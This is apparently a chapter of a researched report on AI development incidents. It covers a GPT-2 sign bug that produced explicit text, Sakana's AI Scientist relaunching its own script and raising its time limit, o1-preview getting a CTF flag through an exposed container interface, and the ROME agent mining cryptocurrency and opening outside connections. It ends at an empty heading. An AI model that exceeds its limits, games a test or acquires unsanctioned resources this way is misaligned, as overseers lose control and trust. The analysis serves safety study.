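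The penalty was necessary because a reward model can give high scores to nonsense. When the researchers left it out of a related experiment that used an automatic classifier to score text for positive sentiment, GPT-2 produced strings of repeated words such as "easily easily easily". The penalty discourages such text because the original model would almost never write it.

A change to the code introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues explain that this alone would usually have produced incoherent text, because reversing the whole objective turns the penalty for drift into a bonus. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. The penalty was therefore reversed twice and still favoured natural language, while the preference score was reversed only once.

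Some invented numbers show the effect. Write p for the whole penalty, and suppose that the model could learn to produce one of three kinds of text:

| Kind of text | Score r | Penalty p | Intended objective, r − p | Whole objective reversed, −r + p | Only the score reversed, −r − p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful and fluent | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Sexually explicit and fluent | −3 | 1 | −4 | 4 | 2 |
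| Gibberish | 4 | 12 | −8 | 8 | −16 |

With no penalty, gibberish scores highest, at 4. Cheerful text scores highest under the intended objective, and gibberish does again if the whole objective is reversed. If only the preference score changes sign, explicit text scores highest, at 2, because it is what the judges like least of the text the original model might plausibly write.

The judges rated sexually explicit text lowest because their instructions told them to treat it, and other offensive passages, as strongly negative even if the mood was cheerful. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening passage was. Ziegler and colleagues called the result "maximally bad output". They did not publish the faulty line of code. *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd* (2024), a video script by Jai, suggests that somebody may have deleted a single minus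 sign from a value that the program used in two places, but presents this as a guess.

The researchers were asleep while the model trained and noticed the problem only after training had finished. The labellers, freelancers who judged the continuations through a company called Scale AI, were the people most likely to have seen the text earlier. Ziegler and colleagues say that a labeller with the power to stop the training could have prevented the outcome, though they do not say outright that the labellers saw the text.

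The labellers had no such power. The labelling system showed them a passage with four continuations and recorded which one they picked, so a labeller given four explicit continuations could only choose among them. Honest answers may even have made things worse. If the reward model was still learning from new labels, each judgement against explicit text would have trained it to score such text lower, and the reversed sign would have turned the lower score into a higher reward.

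Ziegler and colleagues proposed a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets an assembly-line worker stop the line when something is wrong. It would let any labeller stop a training process that had gone bad. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) gives the usual delay between generating a sample and getting a label back as about 30 minutes when people were labelling during training, so a labeller could have raised the alarm while the researchers slept.

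Letting labellers stop a training run helps only if they see what the current model writes and recognise the fault. In some of its experiments, OpenAI collected all the labels beforehand, using text from the original model, so the labellers would have seen nothing unusual to report. Explicit text in response to an innocent passage is hard to miss, but the labellers who compared summaries preferred the ones copied from the source text and would have had no reason to stop the run.

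## Two language-model agents that exceeded their instructions in 2024

The version of GPT-2 that wrote explicit text could only add a sentence or so to a passage. By 2024, developers were connecting language models to software that ran the code the models wrote, so a line of text could start a program or fill a disk. That year, two systems did more than their developers had asked. The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, launched copies of its own experiment and tried to lengthen its time limit. OpenAI's o1-preview got the answer to a hacking exercise through a part of the test system that OpenAI had accidentally left open. Each case can be read as a system gathering resources to reach its goal or, less alarmingly, as a system trying to get past an error.

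### How the AI Scientist did research

Sakana AI built the AI Scientist with researchers from the University of Oxford, the University of British Columbia and other institutions, and announced it in August 2024. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu et al., 2024) describes a program that sends prompts to an existing language model, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o, and acts on the replies. The program works only on machine learning, where experiments can run entirely on a computer.

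Each project starts from a template, a small working experiment written by a person. One template trains a small language model on the works of Shakespeare. The AI Scientist proposes ideas for changing the experiment and scores them for interest, novelty and feasibility. It then searches Semantic Scholar, an online index of research papers, and drops any idea that is too close to published work.

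Aider, an open-source coding assistant that relies on the same kind of language model, then plans a list of experiments and edits the experiment script to carry out the first. A surrounding program, called a harness, runs the script. If the script fails or runs out of time, the harness sends the error back to Aider, which changes the code and tries again, up to four times. If the script works, Aider receives the results, takes notes and moves on to the next experiment, for up to five rounds.

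Aider then draws the figures and fills in a blank conference paper section by section, and an automated reviewer scores the result. A paper cost less than $15, and the system could write hundreds in a week. With the language-modelling template, Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed 52 ideas but finished papers on only 20.

The harness ran each edit without requiring a person to approve it first. It also treated a time-out like any other error, as something for Aider to fix.

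### Runaway copies, saved models and a longer time limit

In one run the system added code to the experiment script that started the same script again. Each new copy did the same, and the number of running processes kept rising until somebody stepped in. Dharna and colleagues reproduce the edit. The added code used a call that normally waits until the program it started has finished, so every copy would have waited for the next one and none could finish. The number of copies would have kept growing, but one at a time instead of doubling.

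Lu and colleagues do not explain why the time limit failed to stop the copies of the script. Stopping a program does not always stop the other programs it has started, so the harness may have stopped the first script when its time ran out and left the later copies running.

In another run the system changed the script to save a checkpoint, a copy of the model in training, after every update. Training usually takes thousands of updates, and the copies took up nearly a terabyte. For example, a model with 10 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up 40 megabytes at four bytes per parameter. Saving it after each of 25,000 updates would take a terabyte, compared with one gigabyte if it were saved after every thousandth update.

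When experiments ran past the time limit, the system sometimes edited the code to raise the limit, in one case from two hours to four, instead of making the code faster. Lu and colleagues call this an attempt and do not record whether any experiment gained extra time.

The system also occasionally imported unfamiliar Python libraries. A library is a package of ready-made code, and importing one runs that code with the same permissions as the script. A team that doesn't know a library doesn't know what it might do with those permissions. Lu and colleagues say this added to their safety concerns, but do not report that any of the libraries was harmful.

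The known costs were disk space, computing time and somebody's attention. Lu and colleagues report no damage beyond the computers that ran the experiments.

### Two descriptions of the sandbox

In 2024 Lu and colleagues wrote that their system, the AI Scientist, had "minimal direct sandboxing in the code". Two years later, *AI Finds A Way* described it as working in "a controlled sandbox environment with hardcoded time limits". These descriptions seem to conflict, although Cong Lu and Jeff Clune co-wrote both papers. The papers also differ on other points.

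| | 2024 paper | 2026 retelling |
|---|---|---|
| Confinement | Minimal direct sandboxing | A controlled sandbox |
| Time limit | Imposed, with no length given | Two hours |
| End of the relaunching | Somebody intervened | The script crashed |
| Attempts to extend the limit | "Some cases" | One example, from two hours to four |
| Checkpoints and unfamiliar libraries | Reports both | Mentions neither |

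According to both accounts, there was a time limit. The experiment script could still start far more processes than anyone wanted and write nearly a terabyte of data, so any limits on processes or storage were loose. A time limit alone is not a sandbox in the sense used here, because it restricts only how long a program runs.

Both descriptions could be true, since the phrase "in the code" does not rule out protections outside it. The researchers might have run the whole program on a machine with separate protections, such as a disposable server. But neither account mentions any, and the 2024 paper advises others to add basic ones.

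The 2024 description deserves more weight because the researchers wrote it soon after the events, gave more detail, and admitted a weakness in their own system. In the retelling, "sandbox" is probably a loose term for the scripts and folders where the experiments ran.

The difference in how the relaunching ended matters less, because a script could crash and still leave processes for somebody to clear up. But readers who know only the 2026 version could think that the problem ended by itself and that it happened inside a secure environment, neither of which the original paper supports.

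### The researchers' advice and the case for loose limits

Lu and colleagues recommended strict sandboxing for anyone who runs the AI Scientist. They suggested running it in a container (an isolated set of processes that shares the host computer's operating-system kernel), blocking internet access except to Semantic Scholar, and limiting storage. A storage limit would have cut off the run that saved every checkpoint. They did not suggest limiting the number of processes, which was the limit needed to contain the relaunching script.

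The 2024 paper also describes a benefit of having few restrictions. One template was for studying grokking, in which a neural network suddenly starts to do well on new examples long after it has learned its training examples. The researchers forgot to create the folder where this template saves its results. The system caught and fixed the error in every run that went on to produce a paper. It also produced plots that were not in the templates, some of which the researchers found surprising and useful.

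Creating the folder and raising the time limit were much the same kind of act, because in both cases the script failed and the system changed something until the failure went away. Only one of the changes suited what the researchers wanted, and the system could not have learned which one from the error messages.

This is a fair argument against a sandbox that lets a script write only to existing folders, but a weak one against the sandbox that Lu and colleagues recommended. A container with its own limited disk space would still have let the system create the missing folder, and making plots does not require a terabyte of storage or an open internet connection.

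Later versions gave the system more freedom over its code. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode without templates, in which the AI Scientist writes its first script itself, then uses tree search to try several versions of an experiment and build on those that work best. With the organisers' consent, the team sent three of the resulting papers to a workshop at a major machine-learning conference. One scored above the workshop's average acceptance threshold. The team withdrew it because they had decided in advance to withdraw any paper the system wrote.

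Some other groups built their research agents with tighter limits. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) describes an agent that runs each experiment in a container with fixed memory and, by default, no network connection. The system in *Closing the empirical loop* (2025) has limits on running time and storage, and a check on every library it requests.

### Gathering resources or fixing an error

Sakana AI's announcement encouraged the more dramatic reading by saying that the system sometimes did unexpected things to increase its chance of success, "such as modifying and launching its own execution script!" The technology site Ars Technica covered the story, and other sites passed on its report in different words. Slashdot titled its version *Research AI Model Unexpectedly Modified Its Own Code To Extend Runtime*. The passage quoted in NISO's *Sakana's AI Scientist Creates a Stir!* (2024) says only that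 the system was attempting to modify its experiment code, which is closer to what Lu and colleagues describe.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, found the case alarming in *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger* (2024). In his view, the system had sought more computing time, more storage and more copies of itself, all to write a paper. He thought this looked like instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals tend to seek resources and other things that help with almost any goal. He also called the case a harmless toy example, and was glad to have one before anything serious happened.

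Mowshowitz's post quotes Anders Sandberg, who thought the incidents sounded much like Eurisko's. The comparison fits in one respect, since Eurisko's rules could rewrite the safeguards Lenat put in the code. Sandberg also argued that researchers may reasonably accept weak protection while the risk is low, but he worried that they could get used to it and find security slow and expensive to add later.

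Other readers thought the system had simply written bad code. Jimmy Koppel, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*, pointed out that Aider shows a language model an error and asks for a fix. If the error is that the script ran out of time, raising or removing the limit is an obvious fix. On this view, the system was responding to an error message about time, not seeking time as a resource.

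The commenter nostalgebraist replied to Mowshowitz after going through the released code and prompts. The prompts did not mention the time limit or tell the system to leave it alone. Nor did they distinguish the experiment script, which the system was supposed to edit, from the harness that ran it. In the released version the harness enforces the limit, and the system apparently cannot change the harness. But the edit in Sakana AI's screenshot changed timing code that looked like part of the experiment script. If so, the system altered a number in the file it had been told to work on, not the program that controlled it.

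The same commenter attributed the relaunching to the wording of the prompt. The researchers wrote that "we will run the command" after each change, then added in capital letters that the change must use this command format. They meant that the harness would run the script and that the edited code had to be compatible with the command. A model could easily read this as an instruction to put the command into the script, which would make the script relaunch itself.

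This explanation is persuasive but not certain. The screenshots did not match anything in the published experiment logs, and the one about the time limit seemed to come from an earlier version of the code. As nostalgebraist acknowledged, that version might have included a note about leaving the limit alone. Lu and colleagues, who had seen the earlier code, say that the system tried to bypass a limit they had imposed.

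Some of the four behaviours support the alarming reading less than others. Saving every checkpoint used a lot of storage without helping the experiment, and the copies of the script waited for one another and could not finish. Neither would have been useful to a system that wanted resources to complete its paper. Importing an unfamiliar library may have been an ordinary choice of tool. Mowshowitz wrote that the system was downloading libraries, but the paper says only that it imported them, and importing a library does not by itself download it.

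Extending the time limit is the best evidence for alarm, because more time would help a slow experiment to finish. Even so, the system's known abilities suggest carelessness rather than strategy. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), an independent test, found that it failed to run five of twelve ideas because of coding errors and often cycled through faulty versions of the same code. One experiment was meant to compare the settings 2, 3, 4 and 5 but used 2 every time. Lu and colleagues report that the system had trouble telling which of two numbers was larger. They also found that some of its language-model experiments scored well because the code leaked information about the text the model was meant to predict. They say that these ideas "effectively cheat", but a programmer can introduce such a leak by accident.

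Another commenter on Mowshowitz's post compared the system to a junior engineer who lengthens a time limit so that a failing test will pass, without understanding what the test is for. The commenter added that the reason might not matter, because the system had still removed a barrier that people had put there. The immediate damage is indeed the same, since a terabyte of checkpoints fills the disk whether the system wrote the code carelessly or cunningly.

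Why the system raised the limit matters for predicting what it will do next. If it did so because nothing marked the limit as fixed, a clear instruction might stop it. If it would keep raising the limit after being told not to, only a limit it cannot change would work. An experimenter could find out by running the same slow experiments with and without the instruction and counting how often the system edits the limit. Without such a result, careless code written in response to unclear prompts is the better explanation.

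### The hacking exercise with a missing target

A month after Sakana AI's announcement, OpenAI described a case that is harder to blame on sloppy programming. It involved o1-preview, an early version of o1, a language model that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to write out a chain of reasoning before it answers. As part of its safety testing, OpenAI gave o1-preview more than a hundred capture-the-flag challenges, which are puzzles from hacking competitions. In each challenge, the contestant has to find a weakness in deliberately vulnerable software and use it to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called the flag.

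In the system card it published that September, OpenAI (2024) describes an incident involving a "pre-mitigation" version of o1-preview. OpenAI kept this version for research, and it lacked the extra safety training of the released model. The model could use a standard set of security tools for up to 60 rounds in each attempt.

In this challenge, the vulnerable software was supposed to run in a container that the model could reach over a network, but a bug in OpenAI's test system stopped the container from starting. When the model could not connect, it suspected a fault in the service that translates names into network addresses and scanned the network for the target. Instead, it found the management interface for the containers, on the virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating-system kernel) that hosted them. OpenAI had misconfigured the network and left this interface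 open to the model.

The model used the interface to list the containers on the host and identified the broken one. It briefly tried to work out why the container had not started, but could not fix it. It then started a new copy, with the start-up command changed to print the flag. The flag appeared in the container's log, which the model could read through the same interface.

Gaining control over other containers required very little skill at breaking into computers. Somebody had made a mistake in setting up the network that left the interface open, so the model did not have to defeat any protection to use it. The model was fairly weak at hacking. According to OpenAI, this version performed about as well as the final one, which solved 43 per cent of the high-school challenges, none of the college ones and 7.3 per cent of the professional ones. OpenAI rated its cybersecurity risk as low.

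OpenAI called this reward hacking, but in the terms used here it is specification gaming, because OpenAI's account describes a test and not a training run with a reward. The written objective was to obtain the flag, and OpenAI wanted to learn whether the model could exploit the vulnerable software. The model got the flag without exploiting that software. The missing target and the open interface were both accidents, whereas researchers deliberately set up the obstacle in the CAPTCHA test of GPT-4. The case is therefore a development incident, even though it happened during a safety test.

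OpenAI notes that most of the professional-level challenges that o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini solved involved shortcuts the organisers had not foreseen. In one, the models used a simple programming technique where the organisers had expected an advanced one. A shortcut like that still defeats the vulnerable software, which is the point of the exercise, but the shortcut through the management interface bypassed the exercise entirely.

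### What OpenAI's security claim covers

The model might have been able to do more, because someone who controls the management interface of an ordinary container system can usually take control of the whole host, for example by starting a container that has access to the host's files. OpenAI replied that its test system did not rely for security on the separation between container and host or on the boundary of the virtual machine, and that the system "remained secure as it was designed to" despite the mistake.

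The claim makes sense as a matter of design, because anyone who tests a model's hacking ability should expect it to break out of a container sooner or later. A cautious engineer would therefore assume the model might take over both the container and the virtual machine, keep nothing valuable in either, and put the important barriers further out, for instance in a network that blocks connections from the virtual machine to anything else. Containers would still be useful for separating challenges, but an escape from one would not be an emergency.

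OpenAI does not describe the outer barriers, so an outside reader cannot judge how strong they were. The incident did not test them either. In OpenAI's account, the model used the interface to investigate the fault and obtain the flag, after which it had no further reason to explore. It did not try to leave the virtual machine, so the lack of further harm does not show how strong the outer barriers were.

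The mistake also shows that an inner barrier can fail without anyone noticing. OpenAI presumably had not intended to give the model control over other containers, and it evidently did not find the open interface before the model did. A developer with no second barrier would have had to rely on the model using that access only to get the flag.

### Why OpenAI called it both benign and power-seeking

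OpenAI described the behaviour as "benign" and within the range of troubleshooting it expects models to do, but also saw in it important features of "instrumental convergence and power seeking". Its reason was that the model, unable to reach its target, had obtained access to the host and used it to get the flag by a route nobody had planned.

The two descriptions are compatible. The first covers what the model did on this occasion. It read text that OpenAI had asked it to find, inside OpenAI's own test system, and unlike some agents two years later, it did not reach another organisation's computers. The second is about the pattern of behaviour, since a model that responds to an obstacle by acquiring more access could do harm if it had a different goal or if the extra access included important systems.

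There is a strong case that most of the model's steps were ordinary troubleshooting. A technician who can't reach a server will check its name, look for it on the network and find out whether it is running. The attempt to repair the container also counts in the model's favour, because a working container would have let it do the exercise as OpenAI had intended. The model had also been told to break into something, and when the task is to find weaknesses, a badly protected interface looks much like the next step.

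The last step is harder to explain as maintenance. A technician might restart a broken server, but making it print the answer does not help repair it. Human hacking competitions usually forbid attacks on the organisers' own machines, and a contestant who did this would probably be disqualified. OpenAI's account does not quote the model's instructions, so it is unclear whether they included such a rule. OpenAI says that reward hacking tended to occur in tasks that were underspecified or that bugs had made impossible, which suggests that nobody had clearly stated what the model was not allowed to do.

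Other results in the same system card offer some support for the alarming reading. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, gave o1-preview goals that conflicted with those of its supposed developers and strongly pushed the model to pursue them. The model sometimes manipulated data to make its actions look acceptable. Apollo concluded that the model had the basic abilities needed for simple scheming, which it defined as gaming oversight to achieve a goal. But Apollo staged these tests to include a conflict. In the hacking exercise, the model had the goal OpenAI gave it, and OpenAI reports no attempt by the model to conceal what it had done.

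The evidence therefore supports a fairly modest version of the alarming reading. o1-preview gained more power without needing to want it. It had a goal, an obstacle and an open interface, and it was persistent enough to use the interface to get around the obstacle. This is a stronger case than the AI Scientist's, because the extra access worked and o1-preview reached it through a series of sensible steps. The AI Scientist stayed mostly within a file it was supposed to edit, and two of its four odd behaviours only hindered its own work.

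OpenAI says that o1-preview's better reasoning led to more reward hacking, and presents the incident as one noteworthy example, but does not say how often such incidents occurred. In its system card for the full version of o1, published in December 2024, OpenAI (2024) says it did not observe the reward hacking on its cybersecurity tasks that it had observed with o1-preview.

This is weak evidence that o1 was less inclined to take such shortcuts, because OpenAI had changed its evaluation method. OpenAI says the change affected the results only slightly, but o1-preview's score on the college-level challenges rose from zero in the September card to 25 per cent in the December one. The original incident also depended on two accidents, a target that failed to start and an interface that should have been closed. OpenAI does not say whether it had corrected them before it tested o1. If it had, o1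 could not have reached the flag in the same way, even if it was inclined to.

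## Why the harm stayed small

The published accounts of these incidents mention no injuries and few losses beyond wasted time, deleted test files and some disk space. Several of the faults were still serious. An evolved brake controller applied enormous forces to an aircraft, and a language model took control of containers on the computer that hosted its test.

An incident does serious harm only if five conditions hold: the system takes an unwanted action, the action reaches something valuable, the system can damage it, nobody stops the system in time, and nobody can undo the damage. The harm stays small if any one of these is missing, so a mild outcome alone isn't enough to tell which one was missing.

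### The five steps

Developers can often stop an unwanted action from happening again by improving the objective. Weimer (2013), a co-creator of the program repair tool GenProg, gives an example in *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*. A web server had a security hole in the code for POST requests, which browsers use to send data to a site. The team wrote five tests of ordinary tasks, such as fetching the home page, and GenProg closed the hole by removing support for POST requests. When the team added a sixth test, GenProg produced a good repair.

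To do harm, an unwanted action must also affect something valuable. Robert Feldt's evolved software braked an aircraft with forces that could have torn it apart. It did no harm only because the aircraft, the cable and the pilot were all simulated.

Some systems had contact with people but little power to hurt them. Facebook's negotiating programs could mislead a person by pretending to want an item, but they could win only a larger share of imaginary books and hats.

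Some kinds of damage are over before anyone can react, but someone was able to intervene when the AI Scientist's experiment script kept relaunching itself. They had time because each copy started only one more, and the computer kept working in the meantime.

GenProg deleted its answer files in a moment, so the harm depended on whether the developers could recover them. They probably could, either from a copy or by running a correct version of the program again. If the program had deleted the only copy of a year's measurements, finding the cause would not have brought the data back.

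If each step has a probability, given that the earlier steps have happened, the probability of serious harm is the product of all five:

P(harm) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

In an invented example, a system misbehaves in half of its runs, the misbehaviour reaches something valuable one time in a hundred, and each of the other three steps has an even chance of happening. Serious harm then follows about once in 1,600 runs. If somebody moves the system to a computer where its misbehaviour always reaches something valuable, serious harm follows about once in 16 runs. The system has become a hundred times more dangerous without changing. The probabilities can also rise together, since a more capable system may find more loopholes, get past more barriers and finish before anyone notices.

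### Eight cases side by side

GenProg caused more trouble than just the missing answer files. Weimer says that some of its programs killed the shell that had launched them (a shell accepts commands and starts other programs). Others kept claiming memory until Linux, the operating system, started killing programs, including GenProg itself, to free some. Still others e-mailed developers so often that Amazon, whose EC2 service rents out computers over the internet, warned the team about suspected spam. By 2013, at least some of these programs could affect the world outside the experiment.

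| Case | What the system could change | What it lacked | What ended the episode | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feldt's aircraft brake | Pressure on simulated drums | Any physical equipment | Feldt grew suspicious and found the fault | His time |
| Noughts-and-crosses player | Its next move, and so its opponents' use of memory | Access to its opponents' code or files | The opponents' programs crashed | Forfeited matches in a class project |
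| GenProg, deleted answers | Files on the developers' computer | Anything valuable to delete, as far as is known | Developers inspected the perfect scores | The answer files and a ruined search |
| GenProg, e-mails | Developers' inboxes | Money and physical equipment, as far as is known | Probably Amazon's warning | Unwanted e-mail |
| GPT-2 with reversed reward | A sentence or so of text | Any way to run code or publish | The training run finished | A wasted run, and perhaps unpleasant reading for labellers |
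| Tokamak controller | Magnetic coils in a real reactor | Control of anything else | Physicists objected, and the team removed some coils from its control | Mechanical strain |
| AI Scientist | Its script, running processes and disk space | Laboratory equipment | Somebody stopped the runaway copies | Computing time, nearly a terabyte of storage and staff attention |
| o1-preview | Containers on the test host | A route to anything valuable, if the outer barriers were sound | It obtained the flag | One invalid test result |

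In three of the eight cases, nobody stopped the system. The opponents' programs crashed, the GPT-2 run finished, and o1-preview got what it was looking for. Developers also noticed GenProg's missing files only after it had deleted them. At least in these cases, the harm stayed small less because people supervised the systems than because the systems could change only a few things.

### Three reasons for a harmless outcome

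Text generators did little harm because they had no means of acting. The GPT-2 model with the reversed reward could only continue a passage, and no software carried out what it wrote. This protection works however badly a model behaves, but it disappears once somebody connects the output to a command line or a website.

o1-preview did have a means of acting, and it used it. By OpenAI's account, the developers had built a barrier between the model and anything that mattered, though the model never put it to the test.

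A safeguard is shown to work when a system runs into it, as Eurisko did with the protected code that Douglas Lenat added. Linux gave the computer running GenProg a cruder kind of protection by killing programs when memory ran out, although it sometimes killed GenProg instead of the program that was using up the memory. Amazon's spam warning also worked as a safeguard, but GenProg's developers did not create it.

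In the cases of GenProg's deleted files and the AI Scientist, the harm most likely stayed small because nothing valuable was within reach. Both systems ran on research computers, which mostly hold experiments that somebody can run again. The AI Scientist may be a slight exception. Lu and colleagues advise other users to restrict its internet access, which suggests that their own experiment scripts could go online. They also paid about $250 in language model fees for a batch of some fifty ideas with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the key to a paid account was probably on the same computer. They do not report that any script looked for it.

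Of these three explanations, only the barrier is evidence that a safeguard worked. An agent that runs for months on a spare computer may cause no accidents simply because there is little there to damage, so its record is a poor reason to move it to a computer that holds anything important.

### Changing one condition at a time

One way to test these explanations is to change a condition and ask what would follow. The cases below are hypothetical.

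If GenProg had run on a disk shared with a company's live systems, with permission to delete the company's files, a program that deleted only the answer files would have received a perfect score. A program that deleted every file in the company's folders would have received the same score, unless a test needed one of those files, because the fitness function gave no weight to anything else on the disk. Chance would have decided which program appeared first. In its creators' published experiments, GenProg typically kept 40 candidates for up to ten rounds, so as many as 400 programs could run before a person looked at any of them. GenProg could have deleted the company's files without being any more capable than it was. The company would have lost whatever had changed since its last backup, or everything if it had no backup.

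The web-server study, in which GenProg's repair disabled a text function with no detectable effect on the responses, provides some data on a milder version of this. Le Goues and colleagues used 12,000 recorded requests for pages written in PHP, a programming language for websites, and found that pausing the server to make repairs would have delayed 2 per cent of requests. This is reassuring for a small site. But even if none of the 12,000 responses had changed, the true rate of faulty responses could be as high as one in 4,000, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a site that handled ten million such requests a day would send out 2,500 faulty responses.

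If the AI Scientist had had a cloud account with no spending limit, and nothing else had changed, its misbehavior would still have cost little. If storage costs two cents per gigabyte per month, a terabyte of checkpoints costs $20 a month. If the computer costs $2 an hour, raising the time limit from two hours to four adds at most $4 to the cost of an experiment. The relaunched copies of the script all run on a computer that somebody is already paying for, so they add to the bill only if they keep it running longer than planned.

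The bill becomes serious if a second condition changes and each copy of the script rents a new computer. Suppose the script starts one copy a minute, at the same $2 an hour. After t hours it has rented 60t computers, which have run for an average of t/2 hours each, so the total cost is 60t² dollars. An eight-hour night costs $3,840 and a 60-hour weekend costs $216,000. The delay before somebody checks the account matters more than the hourly price, because doubling the delay quadruples the bill. In practice the cloud company would probably refuse to rent so many computers to one customer, and the researchers would again be lucky that another company had a safeguard.

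In a more frightening example, Lu and colleagues imagine asking such a system to find new and interesting biological materials and giving it access to a "cloud lab", where robots carry out the experiments. It could then make dangerous viruses or poisons that harmed people before anyone intervened, even though its overseers never intended this. The example changes several conditions at once. The system gains physical equipment, the damage becomes much harder to undo, and the system needs to be good enough at biology to make something dangerous. The 2024 version was probably too error-prone for that, so the example is more convincing as a warning about later systems.

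The faulty GPT-2 model could have done harm if its output had been published. A full training run involved about two million continuations. If software had posted one in a hundred of them to a website for children's stories while the researchers slept, the site would have received about 20,000, most of them sexually explicit. The model would have needed no new ability, because the text itself was harmful. The researchers could have deleted the posts in the morning, but children would already have read some. Few developers would publish the output of a model still in training. Somebody might more plausibly have released the finished model without checking it, although anyone who read a handful of samples would have noticed the fault.

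### Missing access or weak ability

GenProg and the text model could have done real damage if they had had more access, even with the same skill, because deleting a file or writing something obscene takes little skill. Getting past a working barrier is harder, and the language models of 2024 were not good at it.

The best published evidence of o1-preview's hacking ability comes from the hacking challenges in its system card. The final version solved fewer than half of the high-school challenges and very few of the harder ones. A near-final version did worse, solving 26.7 per cent of the high-school challenges, none of the college ones and 2.5 per cent of the professional ones. These figures overstate how reliably the model solved challenges, because OpenAI gave it twelve attempts at each and counted the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. If the attempts are independent, a model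 with a 5.6 per cent chance on each attempt has an even chance of solving the challenge within twelve. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that GPT-4o, an earlier model, solved 19 per cent of the high-school challenges, none of the college ones and 1 per cent of the professional ones, though with ten attempts and half as many rounds of tool use.

A model with these scores would probably have failed to break into a well-secured host, so weak ability partly explains why the outcomes of 2024 were mild. But o1-preview still took control of the containers, because somebody had left the management interface open. How much skill a system needs depends on how well the host is secured, and a careless mistake can mean it needs almost none.

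The scores may also understate what the model could do. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, found that o1-preview struggled to use tools in a basic set-up but did considerably better after small adjustments. Only a small proportion of its failures seemed to reflect fundamental limits, and METR could not confidently say how capable the model might be. Apollo Research believed o1-preview could not scheme in ways that would lead to catastrophe, but it called this a subjective judgement, and existing tests could not definitively rule the possibility out.

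Models did not stay this weak for long. By August 2025, OpenAI no longer reported results on high-school hacking challenges because they had become too easy to be informative (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). On other hacking challenges, GPT-5 scored 27 per cent that August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent in November, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025). Reworr, Petrov and Volkov entered GPT-5 in elite hacking contests, and in one of them it did better than 93 per cent of the human competitors (*GPT-5 at CTFs*, 2025). This is consistent with GPT-5's score of 27 per cent, which measures the share of challenges it solved rather than its rank against people.

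By May 2026, two models had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two. Mythos was the first model to do so. Weak hacking ability would therefore not explain a lack of harm from these models.

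Separating the effects of access and ability would require comparing weak and strong systems, each with little access and with a lot. Nearly all the cases up to 2024 involved weak systems with little access. The tokamak controller and GenProg's e-mailing programs are partial exceptions, because they could affect real equipment or other people without any general skill. Both caused trouble, which suggests that access matters even when a system is not very capable. But no early case involved a system that was strong at hacking, so we cannot tell from these cases how well a barrier, or a computer with nothing valuable on it, would have contained one.

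A single case can sometimes separate the effects of limited access from those of limited ability. Karl Sims's creatures were harmless because they could move only simulated bodies, and a better walker would have been just as harmless. The GPT-2 model lacked both access and ability. Even with a command line, a model trained to continue stories a sentence at a time would probably have produced only error messages.

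The AI Scientist and o1-preview are harder to judge, because their goals also affected how much harm they did. The AI Scientist's scripts could probably go online, but the researchers report no harm from this. The system may have been unable to do harm, but its task also gave it no reason to try. o1-preview stopped once it had the flag, and nobody can tell from its hacking scores what it would have done if the flag had been on a computer outside the test system.

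## What happened when agents had a route to the internet

In OpenAI's 2024 hacking exercise, o1-preview found its flag inside the test system and had no reason to look further. In four later cases, agents looked further and could contact computers their developers did not own. One case involved a coding agent that a team affiliated with Alibaba was training. The other three came from hacking tests at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. At least one of the models in these tests was already on sale in a more restricted form, so its case was only loosely a development incident, but none of the agents was working for a customer.

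### Cryptocurrency mining during training

ROME is an open-source coding agent from a team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba. *Let It Flow*, the paper that introduced it, came out in December 2025, but the press didn't cover its account of the incident until March 2026. The team trained ROME by reinforcement learning on programming tasks, and automatic tests checked whether it had succeeded.

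Each task had its own sandbox, where ROME could run code and use tools. The software that managed the sandboxes included egress control, which restricts the outside addresses a program may contact, but some traffic got out anyway. Early one morning, a firewall at Alibaba Cloud flagged a burst of violations from the training servers, including attempts to probe the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

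The team first suspected a misconfigured network or an intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several runs, so the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records. The traffic coincided with episodes in which ROME was running code, and the logs showed that the agent had started the steps that led to it. ROME had used some of the processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. It had also opened a connection to an outside computer, of a kind that can let someone outside a firewall control a machine behind it. No one had prompted ROME to do either, and its tasks did not require it.

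The mining diverted computing power and raised costs, but the team does not say by how much or in how many episodes. The first warning came from a cloud company's security system rather than from anyone watching the agent. Amazon likewise noticed GenProg's e-mails before the developers dealt with them.

The team calls the actions "instrumental side effects" of letting an agent use tools during reinforcement learning. This phrase combines two different explanations. An instrumental action helps an agent towards its goal, but mining cryptocurrency does not help a program pass its tests. If the mining was a side effect, it had some other cause, which the team does not identify. If ROME had installed a software package containing a hidden mining program, the logs would also have shown the agent starting the step that led to the mining. The team's description suggests something more deliberate,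 but readers can't check because the team does not quote the commands that ROME ran. It would help to know whether the episodes with mining earned higher rewards than the others. If they did, training was probably reinforcing the habit.

To fix the problem, the team changed ROME's training. It collected, bought and generated examples of security problems, and built a system that added temptations to ordinary tasks, such as a coding job that looks easier if the agent alters protected system files. It then produced examples of safe behaviour in these tasks to use in training. In its account of the incident, the team does not mention changing the firewall or the sandboxes' network rules, or say whether the violations stopped.

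### The attack on Hugging Face

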